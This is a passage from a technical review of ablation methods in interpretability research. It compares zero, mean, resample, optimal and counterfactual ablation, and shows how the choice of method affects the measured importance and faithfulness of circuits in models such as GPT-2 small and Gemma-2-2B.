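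The argument doesn't hold for features that are active on nearly every input, because zero is as arbitrary for them as it is for an attention head. It also applies only to removing one feature at a time. If the experimenter zeroes every feature, only b and the error remain, a state that normal text is unlikely to produce.

Subtracting from x, rather than from the autoencoder's reconstruction of x, keeps the error term in the activation. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the intact network, 2.2 when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and 2.0 when the experimenter also zeroes the feature. Comparing 2.0 with 3.0 would attribute the whole drop of 1.0 to the feature, although 0.8 of it comes from discarding the error term. Reconstructions may also lie some way from natural activations, which is another reason to keep the error.

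Marks and colleagues treat each error term as a unit alongside the features, estimate how much each unit affects the output, and keep the units with large effects in the circuit. They tested this on subject-verb agreement in two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For example, the model must follow "The teacher" with "is" and "The teachers" with "are".

The paper uses a different replacement value for each job. With a pair of sentences such as these, it writes in the feature's value from the other sentence. With only a single input, it writes in zero. To test a finished circuit, it sets everything outside the circuit to its average at that position in the sentence. The faithfulness score is then

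faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(C) is the average score with only the circuit C left intact, m(M) is the full model's score, and m(∅) is the score with every unit at its average. This subtracts whatever the model can achieve from the averages alone, so a circuit gets no credit for it.

About 100 units accounted for most of the performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did in Gemma-2-2B. Explaining half of the performance with neurons took around 1,500 and 50,000, respectively. These scores leave out the first third of the circuit, where features tend to respond to particular words. The comparison also favors the features, because each error term is a whole vector and can carry far more information than a neuron. Performance collapsed when Marks and colleagues removed the error terms for the residual stream, but removing those for the attention and MLP outputs did less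 harm.

### A head that seemed to drive a feature

Zeroing a feature can be reasonable even when zeroing the attention head that drives it is not. A May 2026 forum post described a case in Gemma-2-2B. The author had trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the residual stream after layer 12, and it captured 85% of the variance in the activations. One feature was active on the second occurrence of a repeated word. To find which attention head drove it, the author ablated layer-12 heads one at a time on 2,000 artificial prompts in which a pair of tokens appears and the first token later repeats.

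| Ablated head in layer 12 | Change in the feature under zero ablation | Change under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

The author first drafted an account based only on the zero-ablation results, in which head 3 (L12H3) drives the feature. Under mean ablation, the same head appeared to suppress the feature slightly. The two methods don't always conflict. When the author ablated head 6, a different feature fell by about 30% under both.

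The author blames the off-distribution zero, but a simpler possibility is that head 3 adds about the same amount to the feature on every prompt, so the average preserves nearly all of its contribution. That constant could be a general offset. It could also be a signal that marks repetition, because the author averaged over prompts that all contain a repeat. As with the IOI sentences, a mean over similar prompts without a repeat would help distinguish the two.

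This is one informal observation, and its author warned against relying on the exact figures. The author used only artificial prompts and did not try resample ablation, other layers or autoencoders of other sizes. The author also did not ablate several heads together, which could have shown whether other heads can perform the same function as head 3.

### When one feature is only part of the concept

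Zeroing a feature and projecting out its direction give different results when that direction is not at right angles to the direction of another active feature. Suppose the unit vectors v_1 and v_2 have a dot product of 0.6, and an activation consists of 5·v_1 + 5·v_2. Its coordinate along v_1 is 5 + 3 = 8, because the second feature contributes 3. Zeroing the first feature leaves 5·v_2, which still has a coordinate of 3 along v_1, so a later component that reads along v_1 would still receive a weaker version of the concept. Projection brings that coordinate to 0, but it also removes part of the second feature, whose own coordinate falls from 8 to 3.2 instead of to 5.

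Tigges and colleagues found one direction that separates positive from negative sentiment and another for emotionally charged words in general. If x is the "charged" direction and y the sentiment direction, a positive word is roughly x + y and a negative word x − y. Removing y turns both into x, so the network can no longer distinguish them but still represents both as emotionally charged. Whether the ablation has removed "sentiment" depends on whether the experimenter meant the difference between positive and negative or emotional charge in general.

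The estimated direction may also miss part of the concept. In Pythia-1.4b, Tigges and colleagues swapped the sentiment coordinate between pairs of reviews, a form of activation patching restricted to one direction. The swap reversed 17.4% of the model's verdicts when the direction was the difference between the average positive and average negative activations, and 53.5% when the direction was trained specifically to change the output. The trained direction may have captured more of the model's sentiment, but Tigges and colleagues warn that such training can also overfit or push activations off-distribution. They also suspect that their single direction would split into several more specific ones.

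Sparse autoencoders often split one broad concept into many narrow features. Zeroing one of them then has little effect, because the others still carry the concept. This pattern appears in the forum author's repeated-word task, where the model initially predicted the right token about 58% of the time. Zeroing the 5 features most specific to repetition lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, zeroing 25 lowered it by 8.9, and zeroing 50 lowered it by 10.1, while zeroing 50 random features lowered it by less than one point. Most of the ability remained even with the top 50 features zeroed, perhaps in other features or in the error term.

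Subject-verb agreement was far more concentrated in Marks and colleagues' experiments, where ablating only a few features from the circuit eliminated the models' performance, even with every error term left in place. A single-feature ablation that changes little is therefore hard to interpret until the experimenter has also removed the features most similar to it, in groups of increasing size.

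## Separating lost information from false information

An ablation can lower a network's score by removing information the network used or by inserting a value that misleads the later layers. Li and Janson call these effects "deletion" and "spoofing".

In the earlier example of the athletes, the loss was 0.02 for the intact network, 1.10 under mean ablation and 3.08 under resampling. Deleting the information therefore raised the loss by 1.08, and under resampling, spoofing by the donor's activation raised it by a further 1.98.

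A replacement can spoof by making the network treat the input as a different input, as in the athlete example. It can also contradict what the rest of the network has computed from the input, which may push later layers into a state that never came up in training. Only this second kind of spoofing requires an off-distribution state. In the athlete example, every activation might be natural and the network would still name the wrong sport, so checking that activations look normal doesn't rule out spoofing.

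### Total and partial ablation

A total ablation, such as zero, mean or resample ablation, uses a replacement a′ that is statistically independent of the input x. In a partial ablation, a′ depends on x and may still carry some information about it. Suppose a head's output is 6 on Mary sentences and 4 on John sentences, and the experimenter adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the result is 7, the sentence is still about 55 times as likely to be a Mary sentence as a John sentence.

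Every total ablation deletes all the information the activation carried about the input. If one total ablation does more damage than another, the difference must come from spoofing. This is why Li and Janson look for the replacement that brings the network closest to the best performance it could achieve without the component.

### The least harmful constant

Write D(a′) for the average damage that a constant a′ does on the task:

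D(a′) = E[ L( M(x | do(a = a′)), M(x) ) ]

L measures how far the altered network's output is from the intact network's, usually by KL divergence, and the average is over the task's inputs. Optimal ablation uses the constant a* that minimizes D.

The proof that no total ablation does less damage is short. A total ablation draws a′ from some distribution without regard to x. Because the draw is independent of the input, the average damage for any particular a′ is D(a′). The damage of the whole method is then the average of D(a′) over the draws, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value that goes into it:

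damage of any total ablation = E[D(a′)] ≥ D(a*)

The argument doesn't cover partial ablations, because they can give each input a replacement value that suits it. In the extreme case a′ = a(x), the activation doesn't change, so the damage is zero. The guarantee also holds only for the loss and the task used to choose a*, so another ablation could reduce accuracy less or do less damage on other sentences.

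Take the first version of the Mary and John network:

LD = (a − 5) + c − 4·max(0, 1 − |a − 5|)

On Mary sentences a = 6 and c = 2, and on John sentences a = 4 and c = −2. The best constant is 5.8.

| Replacement for a | LD on Mary sentences | LD on John sentences | Average KL divergence from the intact network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −7 | 1.43 |
| the mean, 5 | −2 | −6 | 0.97 |
| 6 or 4 at random | 3 or 1 | −1 or −3 | 0.08 |
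| the optimal constant, 5.8 | 2 | −2 | 0.03 |

Replacing the activation with 5.8 makes the network's output exactly what c alone would give. Deletion accounts for 0.03 of the damage under the other three methods, and spoofing accounts for the rest.

### Finding the constant

If everything after the component is linear, with a slope that doesn't depend on the activation, and L is squared distance, then the best constant is the mean. Li and Janson treat optimal ablation as an extension of mean ablation to nonlinear networks. They know of no exact formula for the general case, so they use gradient descent to find the constant. They start from the component's average over the task. For each new small batch of inputs, they run the network with the current constant in place and adjust the constant slightly to reduce the damage. The network's weights stay fixed.

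For single components, they train one constant for each token position up to the length of the shortest prompt, and one shared constant for all later positions. For an attention head, they train the constant inside the head's output space, which has 64 dimensions in GPT-2 small, compared with 768 in the residual stream. Otherwise the constant could include directions that the head can't write to.

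Gradient descent can miss the best value. In the toy example, a search that starts at 5 and happens to move down will stop at 4, where the average KL divergence is 0.08 and any small step increases it. A published "optimal" figure is therefore an upper limit on the true minimum.

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a work on shrinking networks by replacing some of their units with constants, gives an approximate formula instead. It treats the loss as a parabola around each natural activation, so that the best constant for a unit is

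c* = (Σ h_i·a_i) / (Σ h_i) − (Σ g_i) / (Σ h_i)

Here a_i is the unit's activation on input i, and g_i and h_i are the slope and curvature of the loss at that activation. If the loss measures distance from the network's own output, as in Li and Janson's definition, the slope is zero at the natural activation and the last term disappears. The constant is then a mean of the activations weighted by curvature, so sensitive inputs count for more. For example, if the natural activations are 4 and 6 and the curvature is three times as high at 6, the constant is (3·6 + 4)/4 = 5.5, compared with an unweighted mean of 5. The formula is quick to compute, but it approximates the loss with a parabola, which can't represent a hole between natural values like the one in the toy example.

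### Counterfactual ablation

Optimal ablation does less damage than the other total methods by construction, so a low figure isn't evidence that it measures deletion well. Li and Janson used counterfactual ablation as an outside comparison. It replaces a(x) with a(π(x)), where π pairs each input with one that differs only in the fact under study. In an example from their slides, the input is "When Jessie and James went to the market, Jessie gave the potion to", and its partner is the same sentence with the names Ash, Serena and Brock.

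Matched inputs reduce spoofing because activations at a position carry information about the word there and the words around it. The matched input also has "market" and "potion" in the same positions, so its activations there fit the original sentence. Patching from an unmatched input that begins "After lunch, Ash and Serena" would put an activation computed at "lunch" into the position of "Jessie".

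Li and Janson's circuit experiments fit this explanation. Besides IOI, they used Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18" and should pick two digits above 89. The counterfactual prompt changes the first year to 1801, which makes almost any ending valid. All Greater-Than prompts come from one template, so even a random donor matches the original at most positions, whereas IOI prompts come from many templates. When Li and Janson resampled everything outside the circuits they had found, the KL divergence was 0.056 on Greater-Than and 1.779 on IOI. With counterfactual partners it was 0.021 and 0.191. The tasks differ in other ways too, but resampling did far worse than using counterfactual partners on IOI, where the sentences didn't line up.

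Counterfactual ablation removes only some of the information in an activation, because the replacement comes from a partner input that shares most of the original. The researcher's choice of partner determines which information is kept. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark that compares interpretability methods, that this choice largely defines the task. For one of the benchmark's sets of science questions, some partners keep the question and change only the answer labels. An activation swapped in from such a partner still contains the information about the science, so the experiment mostly tests how the network picks a label.

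For many behaviours, it is hard to build a good partner input. Li and Janson give the pair "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts everything after it, so the activation for "a" in the second sentence replaces the one for "city" in the first, and the activation for "city" replaces the one for "in". Walking directions have the same problem, because swapping "turn left" and "walk one block" changes the word at nearly every position. A misspelled word can also break into a different number of tokens than the correct spelling. For broader questions, such as which components keep a network's grammar correct in ordinary text, it isn't clear what to pair a given sentence with. Optimal ablation needs only a set of inputs and a loss, so it can be used in all of these cases.

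### Results on indirect object identification

Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks in turn on IOI and measured the KL divergence from the intact network.

| Ablation | Average damage per component | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
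| mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, optimal ablation does a third as much damage as mean ablation, so at least two thirds of the damage from mean ablation is spoofing, as Li and Janson define it. For zero ablation, the minimum share is almost nine tenths.

The rank correlation compares how two methods order the components by importance. Optimal ablation's order is closest to that of counterfactual ablation, even though optimal ablation doesn't use matched sentences. This is good evidence for optimal ablation to the extent that counterfactual ablation measures only the effect of losing the names, which is plausible for IOI because the sentences in each pair match closely.

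Counterfactual ablation removes less information than optimal ablation, but its average damage is more than eight times as high. Li and Janson conclude that it also spoofs, meaning that it gives the model false information. For half of the components, however, optimal ablation did at least 88.9% as much damage as counterfactual ablation, so most of the gap comes from the other half.

### Circuits and causal tracing

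The gap also appears when the experimenter ablates many parts at once. Li and Janson split GPT-2 small into 32,491 edges, each carrying one component's output to one input of a later component, and searched for small sets of edges that could do IOI with all the others ablated. They ran a separate search for each ablation method. At 1,000 edges, KL divergence was 32% lower under optimal ablation than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling.

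Li and Janson also scored the circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size did only 29% less damage than the manual one. Under the other methods, the search found circuits with fewer edges that did 84% to 85% less damage. A careful manual study probably found most of the important heads, so Li and Janson take the manual circuit's poor scores under the other methods as a sign of spoofing by everything outside the circuit.

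Optimal ablation trains so many constants that they could do the task themselves. Li and Janson tested this with random circuits of 400 to 500 edges. Under optimal ablation, these had an average KL divergence of 2.72, against 0.18 for the circuit found by the search. The constants do help random circuits, which averaged 4.53 under mean ablation, but not nearly enough to make an arbitrary circuit work. A search could still find a circuit that works by a route the network doesn't normally use.

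Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find where a model stores facts, restores normal activations, whereas ablation replaces them. The experimenter corrupts the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", restores one part's normal activation, and measures how much of the probability of "Paris" returns. Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject by adding strong Gaussian noise to its token vectors. Li and Janson replaced these vectors with a trained constant, which they describe in their slides as something like a "generic country" in place of "France".

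Li and Janson compared noise and the constant in GPT-2-XL. The model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6% on normal prompts, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant, which fits the idea that noise leaves some of the subject readable. Restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability with noise and 42.6% with the constant, in layers 30 to 34. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant. The peak is higher with the constant partly because they trained the constant to make the restored network as accurate as possible. The near-zero recovery elsewhere is more convincing, because the same training could have raised it too.

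The choice also affects how important the last subject token appears to be. Meng and colleagues had singled it out as a special site where MLP blocks process the fact. Under noise, restoring a group of MLP blocks there recovered 19.3%, more than half of the 33.8% recovered by restoring them at every subject token. With the constant, the figures were 11.1% and 35.2%, which suggests that the earlier subject tokens matter more than Meng and colleagues thought.

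### A constant that the network never produces

The optimal constant is not constrained to lie near natural activations. In the toy example, a is only ever 6 or 4, but the optimal constant is 5.8, which lies inside the hole around 5 that training never corrected. It works because the hole happens to subtract 0.8, which cancels the 0.8 that a − 5 adds. Gradient descent does not avoid such coincidences, and there are many more of them in a network with thousands of dimensions.

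Li and Janson reply that almost every intervention is off-distribution in the strict sense. The other neurons in a layer nearly determine the value of any one neuron, so changing one alone produces a combination that the network would hardly ever produce. They argue that an intervention should be judged by whether later layers compute sensibly from the altered state. The constant 5.8 meets that standard, since the output is just what c implies. But we can only see this because we know the toy network's formula. In a real network, the main evidence that the constant is neutral is that it does little damage, and the search chose it to minimise damage.

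Optimal ablation can overstate or understate how much deleting a component hurts performance. If a component always carries strong, exact information, there may be no value that hedges between inputs. Even the best constant will then give the rest of the network false information, and the method will overstate the loss. It can understate the loss if the constant exploits an accident like the one at 5.8. Li and Janson acknowledge that some components may have no neutral value. They also acknowledge that the method may bring out mechanisms the network doesn't normally use for the task, though they doubt that a network would have many such mechanisms for a complex task.

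Retraining the network with dropout could make zero a neutral value. Li and Janson object that this produces a different network, and that dropout encourages the network to spread each computation over many components, which makes computations harder to localise.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which splits a network's weights into small parts, uses a much stricter test than optimal ablation, which requires only one harmless value. A part counts as fully unimportant on an input only if removing any amount of it, alone or with other unimportant parts, leaves the output unchanged. A similar test in the toy example would involve changing the value of *a* gradually from 4 to 5.8 on John sentences. The component would fail because LD is −6 instead of −3 when *a* is 5.

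### The constant depends on the task

The optimal constant also depends on the set of inputs. It is 6 on Mary sentences alone and 4 on John sentences alone, and the damage is zero in both cases. The component appears to matter only on the mixture.

Mean ablation depends on the reference distribution in the same way, but the optimal constant also depends on the loss, so the experimenter has to retrain it for every new task. If a head scores 0.01 on grammar and 0.05 on arithmetic, the two experiments replaced its output with different constants, and each score is the best case for its own task.

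### Later uses and tests

The method suits research that aims to build a smaller network with the same behaviour. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) uses it to prune a transformer before translating it into RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's. Each pruned edge carries a trained constant, and the translation describes the pruned network. Whether the constant is natural matters little here, as long as the pruned network still behaves like the original.

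Optimal ablation has done less well at finding circuits. In an independent test, Mueller and colleagues compared circuits found with counterfactual, mean and optimal ablation. Those found with counterfactual ablation scored best, and the other two kinds scored about the same as each other. But the benchmark evaluates every circuit by replacing all activations outside it with counterfactual ones, which favours searches that used the same replacement. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) follows the benchmark and uses counterfactual ablation for every method it compares. For one standard search method on Llama 3.1, it reports an average distance from the full model's performance of 0.08 with counterfactual values and 0.15 with means, where lower is better.

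Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether a circuit makes the same mistakes as the full network. Average damage can hide differences in those mistakes. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. The researchers kept the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit and replaced the others with constants trained to make the circuit's output match the full model's.

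| Replacement for the other heads | Same answer where the model is right | Same answer where the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| mean | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| resample | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| optimal | about 100% | 10.0% |

Resampling reproduces more errors, but it also breaks more correct answers, so some of the matches may be chance, since there are only two names to choose from. Optimal ablation gives the best score on correct answers and the worst on errors. The training loss includes errors, but they make up less than 1% of the prompts, so they barely affect the average.

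The result was different on a task where errors are common. A small four-layer transformer had to fill in the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, and it was wrong on 35% of the prompts. The manual circuit for that task matched the model's answers more often under optimal ablation than under mean or resample ablation, both when the model was right and when it was wrong, but it still reproduced only 42.5% of the errors.

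Some of the model's IOI errors seem to depend on information from heads outside the circuit that varies from sentence to sentence, so a constant can't replace it. When Zhang and colleagues added 63 head outputs at particular positions back to the circuit and mean-ablated the rest, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced on a separate test set rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

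## How much the result depends on the method chosen

Several researchers have ablated the same parts of the same network in more than one way, and their results follow a rough pattern. When they remove a few components, zero, mean and resample ablation usually either all change the network's answer or all leave it the same. When they keep only a few components and ablate the rest, the results can differ so much that the same circuit scores higher than the full network under one method and ranks the wrong answer above the right one under another.

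### Six choices in one experiment

The replacement value is only one of the decisions that go into an ablation. Miller and colleagues, writing in 2024, count six.

| Choice | Common options | Wang and colleagues' test of the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| how finely to divide the network | layers, heads and MLP blocks, neurons, features | attention heads |
| what the replacement reaches | every later component (a node), one later component (an edge), one complete path from input to output (a branch) | every later component |
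| replacement value | zero, mean, another input's activation, noise | mean |
| token positions | all of them, or only those the circuit specifies | those the circuit specifies |
| direction | damage a normal run, or repair a spoiled one | damage a normal run |
| what to overwrite | the circuit, or everything outside it | everything outside it |

Miller and colleagues compared the tests in seven published studies, and no two used the same combination.

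The second row matters for testing a circuit because researchers often describe a circuit as a set of edges, which specify which head feeds which. Replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit leaves every connection between the circuit's own heads intact, including connections the circuit supposedly doesn't need. Ablating edges replaces those unneeded connections too. Testing whole branches is stricter still, but often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

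### Rescoring the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by replacing whole outputs, and found that it kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues rescored the circuit with other combinations of methods. Ablating edges gave substantially higher scores than ablating whole outputs. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole outputs. Ablating at every token position, ignoring the positions the circuit specifies, also lowered the score. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

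The version closest to the original hypothesis ablates edges and takes token positions into account. Its median score was well over 100%, which means the circuit typically favours the right name more strongly than the full network does, when it is supposed to reproduce the full network's behaviour. The parts outside the circuit must, on balance, weaken the preference for the right name, and the circuit leaves out that effect.

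Even with the ablation fixed, the arithmetic affects the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit difference over all prompts, for the circuit and for the full model, and then divided one average by the other. Dividing on each prompt first and then averaging the percentages gave much higher scores. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 6 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 4.5 and 1:

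average first: (4.5 + 1) / (6 + 0.5) = 85%

divide first: (75% + 200%) / 2 = 138%

The second method gives a prompt on which the model barely has a preference as much weight as one on which it is confident.

The scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt. They were higher for sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the repeated name comes first, than for sentences where it comes second. The scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Those extreme scores probably come from dividing by a logit difference close to zero. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%, even though a logit difference of 2 is ordinary. The wide range among ordinary prompts is harder to explain this way. Miller and colleagues conclude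 that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many single prompts, which fits the later finding by Zhang and colleagues that it reproduces few of the model's mistakes.

Miller and colleagues found similar problems in two other published circuits. One was Heimersheim and Janiak's 2023 circuit for filling in argument names in Python documentation. Heimersheim and Janiak had specified the circuit's edges and token positions, but tested it by resampling whole heads at every position. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit did much better with means than with resampled activations. Restricting the heads to their specified positions gave low scores, although the same restriction had raised the score for the IOI circuit. The heads in the documentation circuit therefore probably also matter at other positions.

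The other circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, in Pythia-2.8b. As in the earlier athlete example, with donors from other sports, accuracy was 0% for both the circuit and a fully resampled model, while mean ablation of the whole model gave about a third. The researchers who proposed this circuit wanted to find where the model looks up the fact and did not claim to have found everything the task needs, so the 0% does not refute their claim.

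Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone does not define a best circuit, because the ablation partly determines the task. They think a circuit specified by edges should be tested with edge ablation, and one specified by token positions should be tested with ablation at those positions. For other choices about the ablation, the experimenter has to decide what the circuit is supposed to do and choose the ablation to match.

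### Errors that cancel

An ablation can also leave an average unchanged by improving some answers and worsening others. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* demonstrates this with small programs whose workings are known exactly. Causal scrubbing accepts an explanation if the swaps the explanation allows don't raise the error.

In the first example, the input is two bits, and the right answer is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The program instead always returns the first bit. The explanation under test is that only the second bit matters, when in fact only the first does. Causal scrubbing therefore keeps the second bit and draws the first at random.

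| Input | Right answer | Program's answer | Error before scrubbing | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The error changes on every input, but the average doesn't move, so the false explanation passes.

This program does no better than guessing. The second example does better. Its task is to add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, but the program adds 2 too many. Its error is therefore always 2, while random answers have an average error of 6. The false explanation is that the last number doesn't matter. Scrubbing replaces that number with another draw. Half the time the new number is the same and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time a 1 becomes −1, the total falls by 2, and the error disappears. In the remaining quarter,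 a −1 becomes 1 and the error grows to 4. The average is

0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 2

so the program again seems to work exactly as well without the part that the explanation leaves out.

Cancellation can happen only if the altered network does better than the original on some inputs, which is impossible when the original makes no errors. The same post tested 24 explanations of a program that added four digits correctly. Each explanation put the digits in a different order, and the scrubbed error rose with the number of steps that the explanation got wrong. The risk of cancellation is greater when a network performs poorly on the task, but it also exists for good networks if the measure has no ceiling. The logit difference has no ceiling, so an IOI circuit can score 150% on some prompts and 20% on others and still have an average near the full model's.

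The post recommends looking at the result on each input, and mentions that researchers at Redwood had also begun to do so. Another remedy is to measure how far the altered output moves from the original output, whether or not either is correct. In the addition example, the output moves by 2 on half of the lists and by 0 on the rest. The average is 1, because movements are never negative and so can't cancel. KL divergence from the intact network has the same advantage. The two programs are artificial, and the post makes no claim about how often cancellation occurs in trained networks.

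### Removing a circuit

Two studies from 2026 compared replacement values while holding the circuits fixed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested five language models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, IOI and multiple-choice science questions. A task's circuit consisted of the units that an automated search ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. The two search methods, EAP-IG and RelP, use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each unit without patching them one by one.

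The experiment removed each circuit and measured the drop in accuracy on its own task and on the other five, giving 180 combinations of model, circuit and task for each type of circuit. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, the drops under zero ablation and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97, whether the search method was EAP-IG or RelP. For circuits made of single neurons, the correlation was 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with RelP.

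The study also compared the accuracy the model lost from removing the circuit with the accuracy it lost from removing a random set of the same size and make-up, and expressed the difference as a share of the model's normal accuracy.

| Circuit made of | Search method | Extra loss, zero ablation | Extra loss, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 |
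| neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Changing the replacement value moved these averages by at most 0.05, while changing the search method moved the average for heads and MLP blocks from 0.56 to 0.11. At this level, the two searches' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined members, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

Some differences between the methods are larger than the averages suggest. For the two Llama models, the extra loss from removing RelP's neuron circuits was 0.48 and 0.49 under zero ablation, but 0.39 and 0.36 under mean ablation. Both methods still supported the main conclusion that removing another task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks hurts performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own circuit.

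This is good evidence that zero ablation did not create the study's findings, but weaker evidence that the two methods are interchangeable. Some of the circuits contained most of a model's MLP blocks. Ablating a circuit that large is likely to ruin accuracy whatever replaces its activations, and such cases raise the correlation. Accuracy can also hide differences that a finer measure would detect, as in Li and Janson's comparison of single components by KL divergence. The study did not run resample ablation or test whether the circuits could do the task alone.

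### Keeping only the circuit

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, ran both tests with all three standard replacements on a newly trained model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. Oskin divided the model into 46,080 parts, one for each MLP neuron and each channel (a single output number) of the attention heads. For each prediction, Oskin calculated how much each part added to or subtracted from the predicted token's logit, and took the largest contributors until they accounted for 90% of the total, usually a few dozen parts.

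| Test | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| remove the circuit: how often the prediction changes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| keep only the circuit: how often the prediction survives | 33% | 5% | 3% |

The methods' results are within seven points of each other on the first test, but on the second the circuit appears about ten times as successful under zero ablation as under resample ablation.

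The difference in scale probably explains much of this. Removing a few dozen parts leaves more than 99% of the network's parts running normally, so the replacement values are a small share of the later layers' input. Keeping only those few dozen parts means replacing the outputs of all the others, so the later layers' input consists mostly of values the experimenter chose.

Oskin also explains why zero ablation gives the most favourable score. In this model, the contributions that push against the predicted token add up to about 20 times the net contribution in its favour, and other contributions nearly cancel them. Suppose that the circuit raises the right token's logit by 4, and everything else together lowers it by 3. The intact network gives the token a logit of 1. Zeroing everything outside the circuit gives it a logit of 4, because this removes the opposing contributions that the circuit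 has to overcome in normal use.

Zeroing also removes support for rival tokens. In a related experiment, Oskin zeroed every part at the position of the prediction, and the model still produced the same token 12% of the time. A score for keeping a circuit therefore means little unless the experimenter also reports the score for keeping nothing.

The 3% from resample ablation may not be accurate either, since resampled activations can push the model toward a different answer. But mean ablation, which has less of this problem, scored almost as low, at 5%. The circuit is probably needed for the prediction but usually can't produce it when the rest of the model has typical activations.

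Oskin then searched for sets of parts that do produce the prediction when everything else at that position is zero. The median set had 8 parts, and 8 parts chosen at random did not work on any of 115 predictions. To check whether this depended on zeros, Oskin instead replaced the removed parts with a rough estimate of what they would normally have added. The estimate came from a fixed linear function of each layer's input, which accounts for about three quarters of what the layer adds to the residual stream. With the same search procedure for both, the median set had 18 parts with this estimate and 16 with zeros.

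The finding that a small set is enough held when the method changed, although a fixed circuit's score had not. The search could choose a new set for each background, so the finding is evidence that some small set is enough, but weaker evidence about which parts the network normally uses. Even when every search used zero ablation, searches that started from different places found sets that shared, on average, only 31% of their combined members, and a fifth of the pairs had no members in common. All of these comparisons come from one small model.

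### Why the methods sometimes barely differ

The earlier study of syntactic agreement found that zero and mean ablation are nearly the same in models whose units average close to zero. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) tested how far this holds in three language models and an image classifier. They ablated randomly chosen attention units in steps of 10% until none were left. These units are the numbers that attention heads compute before converting their output to the size of the residual stream. Besides the usual methods, the study also tried peak ablation, which sets each unit to its most common value.

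The table shows accuracy on general text or images with half the units ablated, averaged over three random selections. Mistral 7B predicts the next word, RoBERTa fills in hidden words, and ViT classifies images.

| Replacement | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (intact) | 60.1% | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| zero | 48.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| mean | 49.7% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| most common value | 51.3% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
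| activations from other inputs | 17.9% to 27.0% | 16.1% to 24.8% | 39.3% |

In ViT, results differ less between the three constants (zero, the mean and the most common value) than between random selections of units, so the choice of units matters more than the choice of constant. In the language models, the most common value does slightly better than the other two at this stage. The gaps are probably small because, as the histograms show, most units vary roughly symmetrically around zero, which makes the three constants nearly equal. A minority of units don't vary this way, and some of those have two peaks, neither of them at zero. The ranking also isn't stable. With 90% of RoBERTa's units ablated, zero gives the best accuracy of the three constants and the most common value gives the worst.

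Resampling did much more damage, but this was an unusual version of it. The donors were random characters, random tokens, text generated by a language model or, for ViT, random pixels, so most of them were unlike anything the networks normally process. That can't be the whole explanation, because in Mistral the generated text did more damage than the random characters, possibly because coherent text gives the later layers consistent information about the wrong passage. In the third language model, OPT 1.3B, generated text did the least damage of the three kinds of donor text.

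A unit's average activation is a good guide to whether zero and mean ablation will give different results, and anyone who has run mean ablation has already computed that average.

### Massive activations

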